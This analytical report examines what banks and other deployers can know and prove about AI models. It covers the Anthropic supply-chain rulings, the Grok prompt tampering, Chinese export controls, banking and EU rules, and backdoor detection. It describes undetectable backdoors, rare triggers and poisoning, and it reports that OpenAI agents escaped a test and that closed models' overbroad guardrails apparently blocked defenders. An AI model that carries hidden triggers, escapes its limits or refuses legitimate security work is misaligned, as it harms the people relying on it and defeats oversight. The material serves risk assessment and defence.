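Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused two days later. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

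On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes this as a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so a disagreement over one customer's contract also affected companies that had no dispute with Anthropic.

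Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the department had misunderstood how the company's technology worked. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system.

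On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion order by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this order relied on a broader procurement law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system or give it unwanted functions.

The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California court's injunction still blocks the wider designation, and the appeal ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors must remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny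 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The appeal court's reasoning matters for open-weight models too, because the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the legal outcome depended on what the company did. Anthropic had acknowledged that it built restrictions into Claude.

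By that reasoning, self-hosting a model would not remove the risk, whichever provider trained it. But the court was interpreting a procurement law and was reluctant to override military judgments during what it called "an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A bank can take the argument seriously without assuming that the ruling applies to banks.

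The department could have foreseen some of this conflict. Anthropic's prohibitions were in its contract terms, and sample tasks would have shown what Claude refused to do. The department could not have tested whether Anthropic would make a later version more restrictive, which was part of what the department feared. Hosting a model's weights itself would have prevented unwanted updates. If an open-weight model refused lawful work, the department could also have retrained it, as independent groups retrained DeepSeek's R1.

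### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had got around its code review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

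In a similar incident in February, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In both cases the public explanation came from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual.

These incidents resemble a model quietly serving someone else's purposes more closely than the access disputes do. A test the day before either change would have found nothing, because the instruction did not exist yet. Asking the model the same questions every day might have caught the change. Ordinary users noticed the South Africa change because it was clumsy, but an instruction to prefer one company's products might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

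A bank that hosts a model writes its own system prompt, so the provider can't change it. xAI's explanation in May concerned the bot on X, and it isn't evidence that business customers received altered instructions through xAI's developer service.

### Hugging Face's open model

Safeguards against misuse can also block a customer with a legitimate and urgent need. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to one account, Hugging Face's defenders used an open model because closed ones refused to help.

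ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* directly supports the first half of that account, reporting that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The article quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which warned after the attack that the guardrails on frontier models "can also block defenders" investigating an attack. The article doesn't identify a closed model that refused Hugging Face's requests or say what the company asked. A refusal is plausible, since Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity work, are too broad. But the article doesn't establish that refusals led Hugging Face to choose the Chinese model.

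A deployer can easily test for this problem in advance. The bank's security team could give each candidate model the records of an old attack, ask it to explain what the attacker did, and note which ones refused. If the closed model refused, the bank could keep a self-hosted one ready for emergencies. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a "tested open-weight fallback". Testing the fallback matters because an open-weight model can refuse such requests too.

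### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon have more say over which future Chinese models foreigners can download. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of them concern AI. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a publication on Chinese technology policy, a provider would need a licence to export a large model's weights and core technology if the model met any of three thresholds:

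- The provider used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in computing, to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance or on a narrower measure such as usage or safety.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is hard to predict because the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often differ.

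The draft exempts weights that are already public, so a bank could keep using its copy of Kimi K3. The ministry has also said that the controls would not cover access through providers' websites, apps and developer services. A foreign bank could therefore keep sending its loan files to a server in China, while the weights it needed to process them at home would require a licence.

The consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but the announcement immediately required exporters to register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. This requirement applies until the revised list comes into force. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to the release of open weights, according to ChinaTalk.

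A ministry spokesperson promised that open-source releases would get clearance as soon as the provider filed the paperwork. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. He also warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese companies and foreign cloud providers.

The Chinese government wants to protect intellectual property and national security, while Chinese developers have won users and trust abroad by publishing their weights. A foreign deployer wants the next version, but testing the current one cannot show whether the government will allow the next release. A self-hosted copy would keep working, but it would become outdated, and the deployer would eventually have to switch to another model.

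### New licence terms for Chinese models

Chinese providers may also restrict access for commercial reasons, as Moonshot AI does by requiring large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. A host that paid the 30% share of revenue that Moonshot has reportedly sought, and wanted to keep the same income, would have to raise its price by about 43%:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 1.43

A bank that used Kimi K3 through such a host might pay part of that increase, but a bank that ran its own copy for internal work would not. Other Chinese providers have set looser terms. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no revenue threshold. The bank's lawyers can find these differences before deployment. They should keep a copy of the licence with the weights, since the provider may change the terms for the next version.

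### American and Chinese government power over models

The American and Chinese governments can both restrict access to AI models. The American order of June 2026 stopped people from using a hosted service, while the Chinese draft concerns the export of model weights and the technology behind them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | The Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to two models in June 2026 | The draft leaves hosted access alone |
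| Weights not yet public | A 2025 rule restricts exports of advanced closed models' weights, but the government doesn't enforce it | The draft would require licences above its thresholds, and interim registration already applies |
| Weights already public | The 2025 rule covers closed models | The draft exempts them |
| Procedure in 2026 | A private letter with immediate effect | A public draft with a month for comments, but immediate registration |

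The American rule dates from January 2025 and uses the same computing threshold as the Chinese draft. ChinaTalk describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025, but the National Law Review found that the government had only announced that it would stop enforcing it. The text remains in the federal regulations, so the Commerce Department could resume enforcement without notice. The rule can apply to weights trained outside the United States if the provider used a facility built around American AI chips.

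The June letter also had a precedent in April 2025, when the department used a private letter to restrict Nvidia's exports of its H20 chip to China. The only public record was Nvidia's financial filing. The company took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed in July, again without a public document.

China can use its power over companies as well as files. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. According to ChinaTalk, such a sale would need an export licence under the draft controls, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

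A bank in Frankfurt could lose access to a closed American model in an afternoon. It could keep using a Chinese model it had downloaded, but might never receive the next version. Choosing a model from a third country may still leave the bank exposed to the American or Chinese government, since many national AI projects start from American or Chinese weights. For example, K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

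The June order and the Chinese draft both concern who may have a model. Neither is evidence that a government has ordered a provider to train a model to work against the provider's customers, though both governments have shown they are willing to intervene in their AI companies' business.

### The limits of case reports

These cases show that conflict happens and that it can start with a government, a provider, a powerful customer or somebody inside the company. They don't show how often it happens, because lawsuits and disputes between famous companies attract reporters, while a hospital that settles privately with its software supplier probably doesn't. Estimating a rate would also require counting the contracts that ran without trouble.

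Case reports are even less informative about concealed behaviour, because these disputes became public only when somebody announced them or users saw the effects. If a model with a secret loyalty had a one-in-twenty chance of public exposure, the lack of a confirmed case in a bank would be only weak evidence that no bank had such a model.

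## What regulators require a deployer to show

A bank that can't rule out a hidden loyalty in its model may still be able to satisfy its supervisors. Financial regulators mainly want evidence that the model is good enough for its intended use, that the bank monitors it, and that the bank could operate without it. The bank can produce most of this evidence itself, but it needs the provider to explain how the model was developed, and downloading a model for free doesn't oblige the provider to do that.

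### American guidance on models

For fifteen years, American banks checked their models against SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The agencies expected banks to obtain evidence from vendors about how they had designed and tested their products. According to RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models*, banks also had to keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if a vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model.

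The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that text on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank validates a model by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it as conditions change. For a vendor's model, sound practice includes understanding the design and the development data, although the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the new text defines "model" more narrowly and streamlines what banks should do to validate vendors' models.

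The new guidance covers neither of the imaginary bank's two jobs. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads the bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

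The guidance does cover a bank's conventional credit-scoring model. If the language model misreads a borrower's income in a loan file and the scoring model uses that figure, the score is based on a wrong input. The agencies count input quality as part of a model's risk, so the bank would still have to consider the language model's mistakes when assessing the scoring model.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) divides the framework into sixteen topics, among them permitted use, privacy, testing and third-party risk, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), most of the framework's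 language is permissive: a bank "may" document one thing or "could" consider another. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published its own AI questions, document lists and risk tiers in September.

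Examiners' questions may be more specific than the published texts. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that American regulators had been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology (carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The three federal agencies declined to comment.

### The bank's American review

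Suppose the imaginary bank is a national bank with $40 billion in assets that wants to run an open-weight model on its own machines for both jobs. An OCC examiner would probably begin with what the bank allows the model to do. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC suggests stating these limits in terms a bank can test. For loan reviews, the bank might write that the model may read one file and return a summary with page references, may not change a record or contact anybody, and must refer the file to a loan officer if a required document is missing.

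Then the bank would rate the risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors in the OCC's method:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- how well the bank can explain the output
- provenance, including whether the bank relies on its own or another company's model

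These lead to four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as being for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 as being for highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or finances. The loan files contain customers' financial details, which rules out Tier 4 for the loan reviewer. If officers make every lending decision, it probably belongs in one of the middle tiers. The coding assistant's tier would depend on its permissions, since a model that suggests changes to a programmer can do less damage than one that can install code in the payment system.

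To validate the model, the bank could run its 1,000 test files through it and compare the answers with its officers' answers. The files should include hostile ones, such as the PDF with hidden instructions. Steptoe warns that a single round of validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates and prompts. The bank's prompts and the types of loan it reviews will change, even though a self-hosted model won't change unexpectedly.

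Human review is harder to demonstrate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject the system's output, and high-volume approvals can undermine their oversight. Ten loan officers each working 160 hours a month would have less than two minutes for each of the 50,000 documents, and reading one in full takes about an hour. They would approve most of the summaries without checking them against the files. The bank should admit this to the examiner and explain which files somebody does read.

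Monitoring runs into the same arithmetic. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may address rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. If the model misjudged five files a month, the bank would have to recheck about 45% of all files, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five:

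1 − (1 − 0.45)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.95

The bank would also want a way to stop the model quickly, a second model it has already tested, and a procedure for officers to work without either model. So far it hasn't needed an answer from the provider, but it would if the examiner asked how the model was trained or what the bank knows about its supplier.

### A supplier without a contract

The US federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on suppliers in June 2023, and the OCC's website still linked to it in November 2026. The guidance defines a third-party relationship as a business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", so the lack of a signed agreement doesn't automatically exclude a downloaded model. But "business arrangement" suggests some dealings between the two sides, and Alibaba may not know that the bank exists.

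Tyche Consulting, a small firm that advises banks, classifies models a bank builds or tunes under model risk rules and models it accesses through a vendor under third-party rules. A model that the bank downloads and hosts itself fits neither group well, because the bank controls it as fully as a model it built but knows as little about its training as it would about a vendor's model.

The 2023 guidance covers a supplier relationship from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. The bank can plan as usual and do a good deal of due diligence from public records. Cooley advises companies to check the developer's ownership and jurisdiction, where it trained the model, and whether export controls or other trade restrictions apply to it. If the bank got the weights from an intermediary, or someone has modified them, it should also trace their history.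 Ending the relationship is simple, because the bank can delete the file or go on using it. But the bank cannot negotiate, because it can only accept or reject the licence as written.

What does the bank lose without a negotiated contract? The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests an addendum for AI vendors that covers, among other things:

- use of the bank's data to train models
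- notice of material changes
- incident reports and help with investigations
- audit rights
- liability for harm

A bank that hosts the model itself can do without the contract clauses on data and changes, but it has no substitute for the others. If Moonshot AI discovered a serious flaw in Kimi K3, it would have no contractual duty to warn the bank, open its records to the bank's auditors or pay for any damage.

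Insurance may not make up for the missing indemnity. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage.

The bank could pay a domestic cloud host to run the model under contract. Cooley says such hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls. A host can promise to keep the bank's data safe and to run the weights it advertises, but it didn't train the model and probably knows little more about the training data than the bank does. A closed provider knows what its model was trained on but could refuse to disclose it. A contract therefore gives the bank someone to hold responsible, but the bank may not learn any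 more about the model.

Under the OCC's framework, a bank that outsources generally remains responsible for managing the risks. Greenberg Traurig extends this to "fourth parties", the suppliers of a bank's own suppliers. For a bank whose programmers used Cursor's Composer 2, Moonshot AI was a fourth party.

### The same bank in Frankfurt

European banks are bound by law where American banks have mostly guidance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires them to inventory, protect and test their systems. Article 25 lists suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, analyses of open-source software, performance tests and, where feasible, source code reviews. A bank can run most of these on the software around a model, but reviewing source code reveals nothing about the model's weights.

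DORA also regulates the bank's contracts with suppliers of information technology services, and requires the bank to keep a register of those contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit, and Article 28 requires an exit strategy. But DORA covers only services that a supplier provides "on an ongoing basis". A single download with no support doesn't easily fit that definition, while renting the same model from a cloud host clearly does. On this reading, the bank must obtain audit rights over a company that hosts a model for an important function, but not over the company that trained it.

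The EU AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" uses, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, pricing their life and health insurance, and controlling safety in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The list doesn't include lending to companies or helping programmers. The bank may therefore avoid these duties if the 50,000 documents concern business loans, but probably not if they concern personal mortgages. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile individuals.

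The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

From then on, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A lender must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it to judge individuals' creditworthiness.

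These duties are written for a deployer that gets a finished loan-review system, with instructions, from another firm, but Alibaba supplied only a general-purpose model. Under Article 25, a firm that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and the Act also counts a firm that puts a system into service for its own use as a provider. So the Frankfurt bank would probably be both provider and deployer of its own loan reviewer. It would have to run a risk management process, write technical documentation, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For credit assessment, it could carry out the formal conformity check itself.

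The bank could document its own prompts, tuning data and tests, but for the underlying model it could only repeat what Alibaba has published. Article 25 addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models.

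If read literally, this requires the bank to have a written agreement with Alibaba, and a standard licence on a download page is unlikely to be enough. Regulators won't have to settle the question until December 2027. A bank that plans to use a downloaded model for personal lending after that date should ask the provider now whether it would sign such an agreement.

### The EU's exemption for open models

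The AI Act also has rules for companies that train general-purpose models, but they are looser for open models. According to Cooley, providers of open models are exempt from certain duties to prepare technical documentation and to inform the firms that build on their models. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The exemption therefore removes the duty that would have helped the bank most, which was to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms like it.

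A model loses the exemption if its licence isn't really open. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses or above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence might fail because large hosts need a separate agreement. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has the standard MIT licence, should pass.

Providers of very large models also lose the open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its provider used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and the largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that. The provider of such a model must prepare the full documentation, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it gives the weights away. A bank could be entitled to more information about a very large open model than about a smaller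 one that fits on its own machines, provided that the Chinese company behind the larger model complies.

Modifying an open model could in principle make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the bank trained a model the size of Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, on one month of loan files. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the tokens and then by six:

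6 × (104 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

If the provider had used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the one-third limit would be nearly 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than 10,000 times what the bank used. Ordinary tuning would stay far below that. The bank is much more likely to become a provider by using the model to judge individual borrowers, which requires no retraining.

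### Singapore

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), covers generative AI directly in its guidelines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028.

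Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, which describes the draft version, says that relying on open-source models doesn't reduce an institution's accountability. It also says that MAS expects thorough due diligence, contractual protections and contingency plans for other companies' AI. The Singaporean bank OCBC already has a contingency plan if it can switch between open models as easily as it says. Contractual protections would be harder to get for a model it had simply downloaded.

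### Hospitals

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is easier to comply with when a model is self-hosted than when it is rented. A company that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and must sign an agreement to protect them. The Department of Health and Human Services has advised that a company doesn't become a business associate merely by supplying software if it has no access to the records. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers therefore needs no such agreement with the model's provider. If it runs the model on a cloud host's servers instead, it needs an agreement with the host.

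The hospital must still analyse the risks to its records, control who can see them and log access. These duties protect the data, so a model could recommend one company's drug too often without violating any of them.

Medical device rules do concern what the software recommends. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, clinical decision support software can stay outside those rules if, among other conditions, the clinician using it can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool that summarises a patient's notes and links each statement to its source might qualify, but software that analyses scans can't.

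A company that sells a medical device built on an open-weight model has to show that the device is safe and effective for its purpose, even if the model's provider hasn't disclosed the training data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe their training data and consider threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in that data. A maker using a downloaded model could describe only the data it had added itself.

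### What a deployer can show alone

| What supervisors look for | What a self-hosting bank can show alone | What needs the provider's help |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness for the purpose | Results on its own files, compared with its officers' work and later loan losses | Results of tests during training |
| Knowledge of data and design | The model's architecture, the licence and any tuning data the bank added | The original training data, what the provider rewarded, and which other models it used |
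| Supplier checks | Ownership, trade restrictions and the provider's public record | Internal security, and who could alter the training |
| Audit rights | Full access to its own copy and logs | Access to the provider's records and staff |
| Monitoring | Errors, unusual outputs and attempts to exceed permissions | Warnings about flaws that the provider or other customers find |
| Exit plan | A saved copy, a tested replacement and a manual procedure | Repairs and continued support |

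A bank that hosts an open-weight model itself can fill in more of the middle column than one that rents a closed model, because it can inspect its copy and keep every log. The right-hand column depends on the provider's willingness to answer, so an American company that publishes only weights leaves the same cells empty as a Chinese company that does the same.

### Whether existing rules call for a loyalty check

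Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance set no rules. American Banker's report on the guidance takes the opposite view, that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

There is a good argument for Harker's position. The OCC's approach depends on what could happen if a system failed, so the bank doesn't need to know why it might fail. A coding assistant that can't install code can't create a vulnerability in the payment system by itself, whether it is careless or disloyal. The bank is also responsible for unlawful lending whatever the cause, so it has a reason to look for problems that no examiner has mentioned.

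But these controls work best against obvious failures. An officer with two minutes per file might catch an invented income in a summary, but would probably miss a summary that is slightly too negative about a competitor of a favoured conglomerate. Fair-lending tests wouldn't catch that bias either, because they compare borrowers by characteristics such as race, sex and age, not by whether they compete with a conglomerate.

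Performance tests can miss even the provider bias that Catal and colleagues measured. A coding assistant that keeps choosing its provider's cloud will pass if the code works. The bank would have to decide for itself to count how often the assistant chose each company.

The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions conflicts of interest, but its example is a conflict inside the bank, between the staff who develop models and those who validate them. Regulators come closest to addressing whose interests a model serves in their security provisions. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework lists data and model poisoning among the threats to banks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to both kinds of poisoning.

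Poisoning usually means that an outsider has tampered with the model or its data, which excludes a provider deliberately training the model to favour itself. A bank could therefore document all its defences against poisoning without considering that possibility. None of these texts expressly requires the bank to test for a hidden loyalty, or the provider to declare that it knows of none.

The existing rules make the bank responsible and limit the damage a bad model can do, but a bank could follow all of them without asking whose interests its model serves. An examiner could still raise the question under the OCC's headings on testing or provenance. The bank could then offer the results of a search for hidden triggers, but no such search can prove that there are none. The rules may change soon. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly, and FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination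 program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked banks how to distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments in its technology examinations.

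## What can be proved about a downloaded model

A bank that downloads a model can establish an upper limit on how often it fails on ordinary files and confirm that its copy is the one the provider released. It can't prove that nobody planted hidden behaviour in the model. Computer scientists have shown that, for some simpler kinds of model, no practical test could determine whether anyone had done so.

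### What clean tests prove

Suppose the bank runs the model on n randomly chosen loan files and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such files, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By the usual convention, the bank rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

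Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.03% of files. At 50,000 files a month, that means up to 15 failures. With only 1,000 tests, the limit would be 150 failures a month. To lower it to one a month, the bank would need 150,000 tests without a failure, which is three months' worth of files.

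Somebody also has to know the right answer to each test. If a loan officer needs an hour to read a file, ten officers would take more than six months to check 10,000 of them, at a cost of $600,000. Using old files that officers have already reviewed would be cheaper. Either way, the ceiling covers only failures that the bank can recognise.

The ceiling also applies only to files that resemble the tested ones. A bank that finds no failures in last year's business loans learns little about mortgages. Even within the sample, the ceiling is much higher for rare groups. If one file in 1,000 comes from a borrower in Taipei, 10,000 tests will include about ten such files, and ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The bank could lower the ceiling for that group to 1% by deliberately testing 300 files from Taipei, but only if it thought to check that group.

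### Why sampling misses a rare trigger

A person who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain. If the trigger is a particular broker's reference number, the bank's old files won't contain it unless the broker has already used it. The bank could correctly calculate a failure rate of zero on those files, and the backdoor would still work on the first file with that number.

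Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. If the model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the number of four-token sequences is

150,000<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>

At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 16 million years. The trigger may not be a fixed phrase, either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. An attacker can keep writing new inputs in the same style, so blocking the ones the bank has found doesn't remove the backdoor.

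A bank that holds a model's weights can search the model for signs of a trigger. It is harder to say whether that search would always succeed if the bank had enough skill and computing power.

### The impossibility result

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

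"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. First, a malicious trainer can produce a tampered version of any classifier that differs from the original on some inputs, but no efficient black-box test can find even one of those inputs. Second, for two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can tell a tampered model from an untampered one, even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

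"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows manageably as the model gets larger. A search through every possible input might find the backdoor, but it would take too long to be practical. The first result also assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and the second assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Few cryptographers doubt either assumption.

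Neither result settles what a bank can find in a language model that it hosts itself. The first assumes that the tester can't examine the weights, but the bank can. The second holds even when the tester can examine them, but it covers models far simpler than a modern language model, which writes text instead of choosing between "approve" and "reject". According to Kaneko, researchers have since written cryptographic mechanisms directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. None of this shows that any released model contains such a backdoor, and cruder backdoors may be much easier to find, as detection experiments have shown in some cases.

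Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training, so the bank can't rely on training the model on its own loan files to remove a backdoor it hasn't found. They also analysed adding random noise to a classifier's inputs. This can work if the defender knows roughly how much an attacker would change an input, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

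### A limit on what outsiders can hide

An outsider who poisons a model's training data has fewer options than the provider. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the planted behaviour. The model has to learn the attacker's secret rule from these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by repeating the training, because a rule too hard to learn this way would have made the attacker's training fail too.

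Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using one rule that was easy to learn and one that was hard. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly to 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recognised it in 85–93%. On the hard rule, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

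The defender starts with examples of the trigger. With only 100 of them, the defender's models were right 51–59% of the time on the easy rule. But the bank would have no examples unless it had already caught the model misbehaving or had a tool that could extract triggers from the weights. Kaneko tried one such tool on triggers made up of several text strings. The tool supplied good enough examples for triggers of up to eight strings, but most attempts with ten failed.

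The result is most reassuring about people who plant text in public code repositories, as Pliny the Liberator did. It is less reassuring about a dishonest provider, who can also edit the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training. Known cryptographic backdoors rely on such methods.

### What each kind of openness adds

If tests can't rule out planted behaviour, a bank might look at how the provider made the model. How much it can check depends on what the provider publishes.

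| Published | What a deployer can check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the model it tested is the one it runs, and what happens inside the model | Where the model's behaviour came from |
| Training data | Whether benchmark questions or suspicious material appear in the data | Whether the provider used this data and nothing else |
| Training code | How the provider selected, filtered and ordered the data | Whether the provider ran this code |
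| Full training record, with saved versions of the model | Individual training steps, by repeating them | Steps that nobody repeated, and whether the data was harmless |

Access to a model's training data helps a bank judge the provider's performance claims. If the data includes questions from a public test, a high score on that test may reflect memorization more than ability. But some providers publish only a list of web addresses, and whoever controls those pages can change their contents later.

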